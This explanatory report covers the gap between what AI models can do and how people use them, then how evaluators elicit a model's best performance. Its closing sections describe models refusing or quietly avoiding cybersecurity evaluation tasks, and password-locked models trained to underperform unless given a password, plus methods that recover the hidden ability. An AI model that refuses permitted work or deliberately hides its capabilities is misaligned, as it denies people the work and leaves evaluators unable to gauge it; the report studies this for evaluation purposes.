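OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines **capability overhang** as the gap between what AI tools can do and what a typical user does with them. To estimate its size, OpenAI counted the reasoning tokens its models used. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, users at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as many as the typical Plus user.

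These figures measure how deeply people use ChatGPT, not how often they succeed. A model tends to reason for longer about harder questions, so a physics student may use more tokens than a cook without using the product any better. A model can also reason at length and fail. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens in the setup where it scored higher. OpenAI calls its measure an imperfect proxy. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, since the document promotes OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments adopt its technology.

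Some of OpenAI's other figures are more direct evidence of unused abilities. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% reasoning and 12% search. Workers who used advanced features also reported saving more time, but people whose work suits those features would probably use them more and save more time anyway.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans suspects the product is the problem. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Evans writes that a chatbot hasn't changed the lives of people who open it once or twice a week and have no use for it on an ordinary day. To him, talk of a capability gap then looks like a way for OpenAI to avoid admitting that it lacks "clear product-market fit", meaning a product that plainly meets a widespread need. Usage data can't settle whether he is right, because people who don't know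 how to use a tool and people who don't need it both leave it alone. Comparing people who attempt the same tasks is more informative.

### Practice with the model

Anthropic (2026) made such a comparison in its March Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, using conversations from one week in February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Part of this gap came from their choice of tasks. Among people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a company, the gap was about 3 points, or about 4 after further adjustments for the model, the country and the type of use.

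The longer-term users were more likely to revise work with Claude over several turns and less likely to give an instruction and leave the rest to the model. They may have learned this from experience, but people who got little out of Claude had probably stopped using it before six months, and early users may have been more technical from the start. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded. Even if practice explains the whole difference, a gain of 3 or 4 points over six months is modest.

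### Knowledge of the subject

Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs reward expertise* that the most important prompting skill is expertise in the subject of the prompt. The example is mathematician Terence Tao's conversation with ChatGPT about a newly discovered counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when a map made of polynomials can be reversed.

Tao's messages were very short and replied only to the gist of what ChatGPT had written. When an answer looked wrong, Tao raised a doubt without flatly contradicting the model, for example "this looks more complex than I was hoping for". Many messages were specific questions, such as why one thing should hold given two others. Tao also suggested other approaches and almost never took the model's advice on what to do next.

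Goedecke noticed that ChatGPT's replies to Tao were much more concise than the ones Goedecke gets on mathematics, and thinks the signs of expertise in Tao's messages caused this. That is plausible, since a language model continues the text it is given. But imitating Tao's style would not get a beginner very far, because someone who can't tell that an expression is more complicated than it should be won't know when to object.

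Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to study how much expertise usually matters, which one conversation with one of the world's best mathematicians can't show. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task, which could be quite different from programming skill. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce.

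A session counted as a verified success if the model classified the user as having succeeded and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Among sessions of the same kind and similar estimated value, novices had verified success in 15%, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28–33%. A background in programming made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for everyone else.

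Verified success may exaggerate the benefit of expertise. The expertise rating depended partly on what users asked Claude to verify, so someone who asked for tests looked more expert and was also more likely to end up with passing tests, which counted as evidence of success. Expertise probably does help, though, because the share of sessions that at least partly succeeded, a measure that doesn't require firm evidence, also rose from 77% for novices to 91–92% for users rated intermediate or higher.

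Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users. This need not conflict with the Tao example, because a session counts as successful if users get what they set out to get. A student who wants a simple explanation of the counterexample and a mathematician who wants a new way to derive it can both succeed. Anthropic's comparison of tasks with similar estimated value only partly corrects for these differences in goals.

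### What skilled users do

A shop owner who asks a model to find the best month in a sales file may know that a large November order was later refunded, which the file doesn't show. The owner can mention the refund in the request, or realise that something is missing when the model answers "November".

It is hard to know in advance which facts a model will need. In *Etzioni on AI*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni (2026) recommends giving the model a short description of the job, then telling it to interview you about constraints, unusual cases and mistaken assumptions before it writes a specification. Etzioni also advises describing the desired result instead of the steps, and having the model write a plan that you edit before it starts work.

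Experts delegate more work with each prompt. In the Claude Code sessions, a typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Across all sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. In the Economic Index, experienced users were less likely to leave a whole task to the model. That can be consistent with experts delegating more per prompt, because someone can hand over a lot of work with each instruction and still return several times with corrections.

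*The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Fable 5.1 built a 3D reconstruction of the writer Umberto Eco's library of tens of thousands of books. It couldn't find a floor plan, so it used a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogues. It identified about 5,000 books and labelled every book as certain, a guess or unknown, so visitors can see which parts to trust. Users could ask for similar labels in a report or spreadsheet.

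Mollick also gave GPT-6 Astra a copy of a forthcoming book and asked for a trailer. Without clear instructions, the model wrote a script, built an animated scene in the professional 3D program Blender, and added voices and music. Mollick could tell within seconds that the result was more ominous than the book. When Mollick later asked for a more cinematic version of a second trailer, the model used its animation as a storyboard for a video generator. Mollick knew enough about film-making to recognise this as a sensible method.

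Broad knowledge helps too, because it gives people the words to ask for what they want. Models often put a small headline above the main one on a web page, and someone who knows that designers call this an "eyebrow" can tell the model to leave it out. Mollick picked these examples to show what is possible, and nobody with less knowledge tried the same projects for comparison.

Skilled users also need to know when to give up on an attempt. When a conversation goes badly wrong, the mistakes stay in the context window and the model keeps processing them along with the corrections, so it may be better to open a new chat with a fuller request. Novices in Anthropic's data were more likely to abandon the task altogether. Of their sessions that ran into trouble, 19% ended in failure without any code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

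Much of this resembles managing people. Willison observes that management experience helps people use coding agents, because both tasks require clear communication and achievable goals. Managers had the highest verified success rate of any large occupation in Anthropic's data, slightly above software workers. But this may be because they were more likely to tell Claude when they got what they wanted, which counted as evidence of success.

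### Learning by trial and error

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured how much people's own adjustments contribute when they get a better model. In December 2023, the researchers asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target image by writing at least ten prompts within 25 minutes. They randomly assigned participants to OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which.

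The researchers then ran each group's prompts on both models. The table shows how much closer the images came to the target than those DALL-E 2 produced from its own users' prompts. A similarity score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Prompts written by | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Running the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 produced about half of the total gain. The other half came from people writing different prompts for the better model. DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts 24% longer on average, and they more often refined their previous prompt instead of starting again. These prompts didn't help significantly on DALL-E 2, which could make little use of the extra detail. The participants learned to prompt this way within one session by looking at the images, without any instruction.

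In a third group, GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt before it reached DALL-E 3, which cut the better model's advantage by 58%. GPT-4 received the prompt but not the target image, so it could only guess at missing details, and it sometimes changed the user's meaning.

Both image models are now old, and the total gain was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. People also had an unusually good way to learn because they could compare each result with the target straight away, whereas a doctor usually can't check a diagnosis within seconds of getting it.

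### Would training help doctors?

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians might have written poor prompts, held on to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), which reviews such research, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The trial also compared physicians with and without access to a model, rather than trained and untrained physicians, so we can't tell from it how much training would have raised the 76%. Lessons in prompting would address only the first problem, because a doctor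 who writes an excellent prompt can still reject the right answer.

It is also unclear what such lessons should contain. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* grouped physicians by how much of a case they entered into a chatbot. No group scored better than the others, and scores varied within each group. Bean's participants often left out something important, but doctors may be able to shorten a case safely because they know which details matter. On this evidence, telling doctors to paste in more text would not be enough.

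### Experienced developers who slowed down

Training and practice didn't clearly help in METR's trial of programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI for each task. When they did, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

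The developers spent less time writing code and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They also said it lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. METR had trained them in the basics of Cursor, but they showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. Those who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down by a similar amount. Becker and colleagues warn that such comparisons within a small sample are only suggestive.

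The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew well. This need not contradict the idea that expertise helps people use models, because Anthropic compared experts with novices, while METR compared experts working with AI and without it. People who know a subject well can get the best results from a model and still gain the least from it. Suppose an expert needs 2 hours to fix a bug alone and 2.4 hours with AI, while a newcomer needs 20 hours alone and 5 with AI. The expert is still faster with AI than the newcomer is, but loses 24 minutes by using it, while the newcomer saves 15 hours.

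METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports that tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include the possibility that AI had no effect.

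The true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks so they wouldn't risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

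METR considers the new data an unreliable measure of how much AI helps, though it thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier. The results also can't separate the effect of practice from that of better technology, because the returning developers had several more months of experience as well as stronger models and more capable agents.

### Do better products make skill matter less?

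Jahani and colleagues offer a simple model of how skill and technology interact. Let θ be the AI model's ability, s the user's skill and x the effort put into the prompt. The quality of the result is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

If each unit of effort costs the user k, and the user stops when further effort is no longer worth the cost, the result has quality

Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

Suppose k = 0.1, and one user has skill 0.5 and another has skill 1. With a model of ability 0.5, they reach 0.6 and 0.8. With a model of ability 1, they reach 0.8 and 0.9, so the difference between them halves. In the experiment, DALL-E 3 likewise helped the weaker participants more than the stronger ones.

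However, the formula describes a fixed task, and people with better tools often attempt harder ones. Anthropic estimates that the value of the average Claude Code session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. Over the same period, software workers and other users both became more successful, but the gap between them stayed at about five points.

Products can take over some of what users once had to know. Mollick didn't know that GPT-6 Astra could operate Blender until it did so without being asked. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial that followed up Goh's results, gave physicians a version of GPT-4 with a system prompt designed for working through a diagnosis together. The system prompt supplied prompting skill that each doctor would otherwise have had to learn. In the SymptomAI trial, chatbots that interviewed users were more accurate than one that let users lead, so at least part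 of this approach can work.

Better products could also widen the gap by giving skilled people more to work with. Mollick's *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026) reports that in almost every company that has aggressively adopted AI, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive. These figures come from conversations with executives, not measurements, and the teams may have succeeded partly because they had more freedom or more suitable work.

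When agents do more of the work, users have more to check. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked in August. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff have started building tools to monitor the agents. Hiring managers there now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, relative to technical expertise, than they used to.

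## Why do people misjudge what models can do?

People often misjudge whether a model can do a job they are considering giving it. Heavy users tend to say that average users underestimate models. This is plausible for long technical tasks, but direct evidence is missing, and experiments have found both overestimation and underestimation. People overestimate how much time chatbots save on small jobs, yet they lose trust in a good chatbot after seeing it make a strange mistake. Researchers can make a related error when they test an old model in a basic setup and draw conclusions about AI in general.

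### Casual and heavy users

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher from OpenAI's founding team, wrote about a growing gap in how people understand AI. He wrote that many people tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and judged AI by its mistakes, while others pay for the latest agents, which can restructure a whole codebase in an hour, and use them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. Willison, who quotes the post, adds that default settings also mislead people. ChatGPT's voice mode, for example, then ran on a much older and weaker model, although people might expect an AI they can talk with to be the smartest one.

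Casual and heavy users use different models in different setups, so both may accurately describe what they saw. They go wrong only when they treat their results as facts about AI as a whole.

People also learn little about recent progress from everyday requests. Karpathy argues that models have improved most where software can check the answer, for example by running tests, because reinforcement learning works well there and business customers pay for the results. Progress on search, writing and advice has been less dramatic. Improvements are also hard to notice on easy tasks. Suppose an old model writes an acceptable email for the shop owner 97% of the time and a new one 99% of the time. Over 20 emails, the owner has a 54% chance of seeing no failures with the old model and an 82% chance with the new one, so the owner can't infer much from a perfect run about which model wrote them. If the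 old model succeeds at a harder job 5% of the time and the new one 70%, a few tries would show the difference, but only if the owner thinks to try that job.

It is unclear how many people are in each group. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots, and that about three in ten think of chatbots first when asked about AI. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, 46% of Americans used AI tools at least weekly, while 44% had used them little or not at all. We can't tell which models people use from how often they use them, and good figures on paid tiers and reasoning models are hard to find. OpenAI found that 14% of active ChatGPT Enterprise users had never used reasoning, but that figure covers only workplace accounts.

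Surveys of attitudes don't settle the question either. Stanford HAI's yearly report on AI (2026) describes wide gaps between what experts and the public expect for jobs, the economy and healthcare. But someone may be gloomy about jobs because they think models are very capable. A direct test would ask a representative sample of people which of a set of tasks a particular current model can complete in a particular setup, and then run the model on those tasks. Without such a test, the claim that average users underestimate the best agents remains a reasonable guess.

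### From one answer to the next

Nobody can try a model on everything, so people generalise from the few answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people do this. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

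For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They should learn nothing about a model's arithmetic, for example, from its answer about a television sitcom. A small language model trained to predict the revisions predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. A right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to affect people's beliefs about a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to lower them. This fits the tendency to treat one failure as the limit of what a model can do.

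Generalising can also make people too confident. Llama-2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly but then failed a basic arithmetic problem, which people who had seen the first answer had become more confident it would solve. This overconfidence can make a more capable model do worse in practice. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The first is always right if people use it only for arithmetic, but the second is right two thirds of the time if people conclude that it can do all mathematics and ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question.

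To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues compared predicted beliefs with actual answers. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the person's belief that the answer will be right, the score before scaling is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

A larger α gives more weight to doubting answers that turn out to be wrong. Each α corresponds to a person who uses the model only when b, their confidence that it will answer correctly, is at least α/(1 + α). For someone who needs to be 50% sure, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.569. For someone who needs to be 99% sure, it had the worst, 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

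The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence, but the reversal in their data is tiny. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and these figures imply that people would have given either model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. People were therefore very overconfident about weak and strong models alike. The study also considered only what people infer from a single answer, and all the models it used are now obsolete.

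### Judging a model like a student

People seem to judge models the way they have learned to judge other people. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) calls this human projection. A person who fails an easy question is probably weak, and one who solves a hard question is probably strong. These inferences can fail for a model, because what is hard for a model may differ from what is hard for a person.

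An invented example shows how large the error can be. A strong student fails 2% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student fails 30% of easy questions and 90% of hard ones. A strong model fails 10% of questions and a weak model fails 50%, regardless of how hard people find them. The table gives the probability that the student or model is strong after one answer, assuming that strong and weak were equally likely beforehand.

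| Observed answer | Student | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy question | 6% | 17% |
| Fails a hard question | 40% | 17% |
| Solves an easy question | 58% | 64% |
| Solves a hard question | 80% | 64% |

Someone who judges a model the way they judge a student would underestimate it after it fails an easy task and overestimate it after it succeeds at a hard one.

Dreyfuss and Raux compared ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, with people on 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT got 82% right and people averaged 67%, but how hard people found a problem didn't predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people found harder, though their expectations fell about half as steeply as they did for a person. They also lowered their estimates more when ChatGPT failed a problem that was easy for people than when it failed a hard one, and raised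 them more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

Even repeated feedback didn't always correct the mistake. In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between giving a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Giving the AI only the hard problems worked best, with an average success rate of 72%. Yet 34% of participants ended up giving it everything. When the researchers removed the AI's human name and typewriter effect and presented it as a black box, only 15% did so. The researchers chose the success rates to make overuse likely, so 34% is not an estimate of how common the mistake is elsewhere.

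Parents and expectant parents made the opposite error after seeing real failures of Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers they saw were equally useless, but some were more like mistakes a person would make. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more human mistake than a list of baby food brands. Trust fell 75% further after the stranger errors. Of the people who saw those errors, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, so the strange errors discouraged people from using a good product.

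*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, found less sign of this. It showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at drawing ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. Bids averaged $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

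One likely reason is that the failures followed an obvious pattern. A person who can see that the tool fails on short diagrams can avoid using it for those. Dewey's misunderstandings were harder to predict. Additional errors lowered bids only modestly, from $0.27 after one failure to $0.21 after five, while the expected reward at the tool's demonstrated success rate fell from $0.45 to $0.25. Participants had to write their own prompts, so they had good reason to expect less than the demonstrations showed, but judging by these figures, they didn't overreact to repeated failure.

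### Too much faith in the time saved

Other experiments have found that people overestimate AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), an early example, reported that people overrated AI agents' performance relative to their own. It also found that they expected an agent's abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they didn't.

People also overestimate what they gain by using a model. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 participants on small tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. People predicted that a chatbot would save them 55.7 seconds per task on average. It saved 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and on the easier tasks it slowed them down by 10 seconds. They estimated well how long they would take alone, but working with the chatbot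 took about twice as long as they expected. Just writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds.

Experience within a session didn't correct this. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to do their first two tasks with AI and others to do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use it. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone, and were less likely to agree that these tasks would be faster without it.

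Experts can make the same kind of mistake on much harder work. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) has since surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate for the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would otherwise have taken a week, but that doesn't mean the dashboard is worth a week's work.

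METR suspects that some of these answers are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group, though they may have overcorrected. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of a tenfold gain or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Still, METR doesn't dismiss the averages, and models had improved a great deal since its trial.

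Using AI may also make people worse at judging how well they have done, according to research reported by Renstrom (2026). *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which unreliable AI advice could make people three times less accurate but twice as confident.

None of this contradicts Karpathy, because Yu and colleagues' participants misjudged whether it was worth asking a chatbot to add 27 and 56, not whether it could. The same person could overestimate the benefit of using a chatbot for sums they can do in their head and underestimate what it can do with a file of 4,000 orders, which they never consider giving it.

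### Papers about yesterday's models

Published research can be more reliable than personal experience, but much of it also tests old models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models on practical work in fields such as medicine, law and education. They used a language model to extract details, mostly from abstracts, and checked samples by hand.

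A paper's lag is the score of the best model publicly available at the time of the test minus the score of the best model in the paper. The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median lag was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers where it could be calculated. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The lag grew by about 4 points a year, and GPT-4o was still the most commonly tested model in early 2026.

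The size of the lag is less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the full texts that the researchers could check stated when the test took place. For the rest, they assumed that it happened 180 days before publication. Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median lag |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 points |
| 180 days | 10.45 points |
| 365 days | 3.83 points |
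| Only papers that state the date (746) | 3.52 points |

The papers that give dates may be more careful than average, but they are the only ones whose dates the researchers didn't have to guess. The typical lag could therefore be much smaller than the headline figure. The lag was still positive and growing under every assumption the researchers tried, including when they used two other measures of ability.

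A study of an old model is still useful if readers know what it tested. But an estimated 52.5% of abstracts worded their conclusions as claims about AI or language models in general, and this share grew over time. Only 21.2% of full texts on models capable of reasoning said whether reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor describe how this could mislead a doctor. A team tests GPT-4o mini with no reasoning, tools or web search and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that AI fails at clinical diagnosis, and the doctor never learns which model or settings the team used.

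### Nine small losses

Several modest weaknesses in a test can combine into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine factors, among them an older model, no reasoning, no tools and a poor scaffold. If each factor independently preserves 90% of performance, together they preserve 0.9^9, or 39%. At 95% each, they preserve 63%. In a version based on published programming scores, performance falls from 80.8% to 9.9%, but six of the nine steps are estimates, and the other three also switch to a different model.

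Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that real factors aren't independent. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games show how far off multiplying their effects can be. With maximum effort and retained reasoning, it scored 98.6%. Lowering the effort to medium reduced the score to 98.4%, while switching to the Standard setup at maximum effort reduced it to 62.7%. Multiplying the two effects predicts a score of 62.6% with both changes. The actual score was 38.6%, because each feature had partly made up for the loss of the other when only one was removed.

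The error can also go the other way. If an agent needs both a search tool and many turns to answer a question, removing the tool already makes it fail, so cutting the number of turns as well doesn't lower its score further. Nobody can use the 39% figure to correct a published score, so it is best read as a warning that small weaknesses can accumulate.

Gringras and Salahshoor point out that a lagging paper may still be right. They didn't repeat any of the tests with newer models, and they didn't find that papers with negative conclusions lagged further behind than papers with positive ones. The lag may still do more to undermine negative conclusions, because a newer model can probably do what GPT-4o could and may also succeed where it failed. Newer models sometimes do worse, though. In a test of care-seeking advice, GPT-5 missed emergencies that 21 other OpenAI models had recognised.

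### The oldest models in the best trials

In medicine, the studies with the strongest designs tend to test the oldest models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, examined 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026. They measured the time between the release of the newest model a study named and the study's publication. The average rose from 1.33 quarters to 6.08 over that period, or from about four months to eighteen. It would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had not moved to newer model families, so they did update their choices, but too slowly to keep up.

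The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for preprints, which researchers post before peer review. Of the 58 trials that named a model in the title or abstract, 36 (62%) used a model from a family its developer had discontinued, mostly early versions of ChatGPT. Among preprints, the share using discontinued families was 16%.

Trials take longer than other studies, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag to researchers' choice of models. They reject delay as the explanation because the 22 trials of model families still under development were no further behind than other studies of such families. This comparison can't rule out delay, though, because it leaves out trials of discontinued models, which include many of the slowest trials. For example, it would exclude a trial whose team chose the latest ChatGPT model in early 2023 and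 published two years later.

If delay is a large part of the problem, choosing a newer model at the start will help only somewhat. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through, which would help in either case. A more basic problem is that only half of the randomised trials gave enough detail to identify the version they tested, the lowest share of any type of study that collected data. For the other half, a doctor can't tell exactly which system was tested.

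## How do evaluators look for a model's best performance, and can they know they have found it?

Even a study of the newest model can underestimate the model's abilities if the setup is poor. Evaluators therefore read the model's failed attempts, fix what they can and test again. Their best score shows that the model can do at least that well. A better setup may still exist, but several kinds of evidence can show that a much better one is unlikely.

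### From a first run to a final score

METR (2024) published guidelines for estimating what an agent could do after a moderate amount of further work on its setup. METR called them informed guesses, but NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, still refers people who test agents to METR's protocol. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a checklist with many of the same steps. Together they suggest this procedure:

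1. Split the tasks into a development set and a test set, and keep the solutions to both out of the model's training data.
2. Choose a sensible basic scaffold, with a command line, room for reasoning and a way to handle long histories. Try it on a few tasks, then run it on the development set to get a baseline.
3. Read the transcripts of the failed runs and note the most important mistake in each.
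4. Sort these mistakes into spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs.
5. Change the prompt, tools, scaffold, token budget or training to address the most important ones, then run the development tasks again.
6. Repeat until no spurious failures remain and you have tried to fix every other major type. METR also lets evaluators stop after the five biggest causes of failure if fixing those only brings up new ones.
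7. Run the final setup once on the test set. Fix any spurious failures that appear there, and let the real ones stand.

A **spurious failure** is one that a small, general fix would remove, so it reflects the setup more than the model's ability. This table gives invented examples involving an agent that enters the shop owner's invoices.

| Type | Is there a fix? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Yes, and it would work on almost any task | The agent stops after each invoice to ask for approval, though nobody is there |
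| Real | No obvious one | The agent can't work out which of two similar contracts an invoice belongs to |
| Trade-off | Yes, but it could do harm on other tasks | The agent checks every figure three times and runs out of tokens |

METR treats a behavioural failure as spurious if an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could spot and correct it. Such failures also tend to recur in the same direction. Always underestimating a task's difficulty is a bad habit of this kind, but erring in both directions may reflect poor judgement. METR also counts ethical refusals as spurious because a little further training usually removes them.

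### Reading the transcripts

A score alone doesn't show whether a model tried. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 runs by nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks. In about 30% of one model's runs, nearly all of its messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it usually submitted as an answer. The scoring code recorded these runs as failures. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the model could solve tasks it hadn't attempted. The transcripts also showed that some reasoning models had hardly reasoned, although the researchers had set their reasoning effort to high.

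Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, so evaluators use software to search them. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe a cybersecurity test with unexpectedly low scores. They searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" and found some refusals, but missed others that were worded differently. They then had a language model sort whole transcripts into four groups, including one for agents that avoided the task without openly refusing. The sorting model also made mistakes, and sometimes started solving the challenge instead of grading the attempt. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise checking a sample of its labels by hand.

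### How much can spurious failures hide?

METR sorted 152 failed runs by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, by type of failure. Annotators picked out the most important mistake in each run, and METR classified 78 of these as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as trade-offs.

METR then tried to repair ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion. The researchers rewound each run to that point, had the agent generate new actions until one didn't contain the mistake, and let it continue. Four of the ten runs then succeeded.

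To see how this could affect a score, suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, and its 60 failures divide in the same proportions as GPT-4o's. About 31 of those failures would be spurious, 27 real and 2 trade-offs. The success count is hypothetical, but the proportions and the repair rate come from METR.

| Treatment of the failures | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave them all | 40% |
| Repair the spurious ones, with 4 in 10 of those runs then succeeding | 52% |
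| Count every run with a spurious failure as a success | 71% |
| Count the trade-offs as successes too | 73% |

METR's guidelines allow all of these treatments except the first, but its experiment suggests that counting every spurious failure as a success is too generous. Of the six repaired runs that still failed, three got stuck repeating an action until the tokens ran out. Fixing one problem had only let the agent reach another. Rerunning the task after a fix is therefore more informative than rescoring the failure as a success.

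The 52% is also uncertain. With only ten runs, the true repair rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%, and some of the four successes might have come from an ordinary second try. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that the method can overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat real failures as spurious, and underestimate it if an easily fixed weakness never shows up as a specific mistake.

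### Training a model to show what it can do

**Fine-tuning**, unlike prompting or scaffolding, changes the model's parameters by continuing its training on examples of the task. This directly makes the right behaviour more likely, whereas an evaluator who writes a prompt has to find words that produce it.

To compare methods like these, researchers need models whose true ability they know. They make such a model, called a **password-locked model**, by training it to do badly unless its prompt contains a password. They measure its full score with the password, then remove the password and measure how much of that score each method recovers.

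*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to elicit the models' locked capabilities. Reinforcement learning, which needs only someone to judge the model's answers, often worked too, but less reliably.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) added a stronger lock based on circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the internal activity leading to an unwanted output. It compared prompting and fine-tuning with activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill from both kinds of locked model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the model with the stronger lock. Combining techniques seemed to help. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can use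 it.

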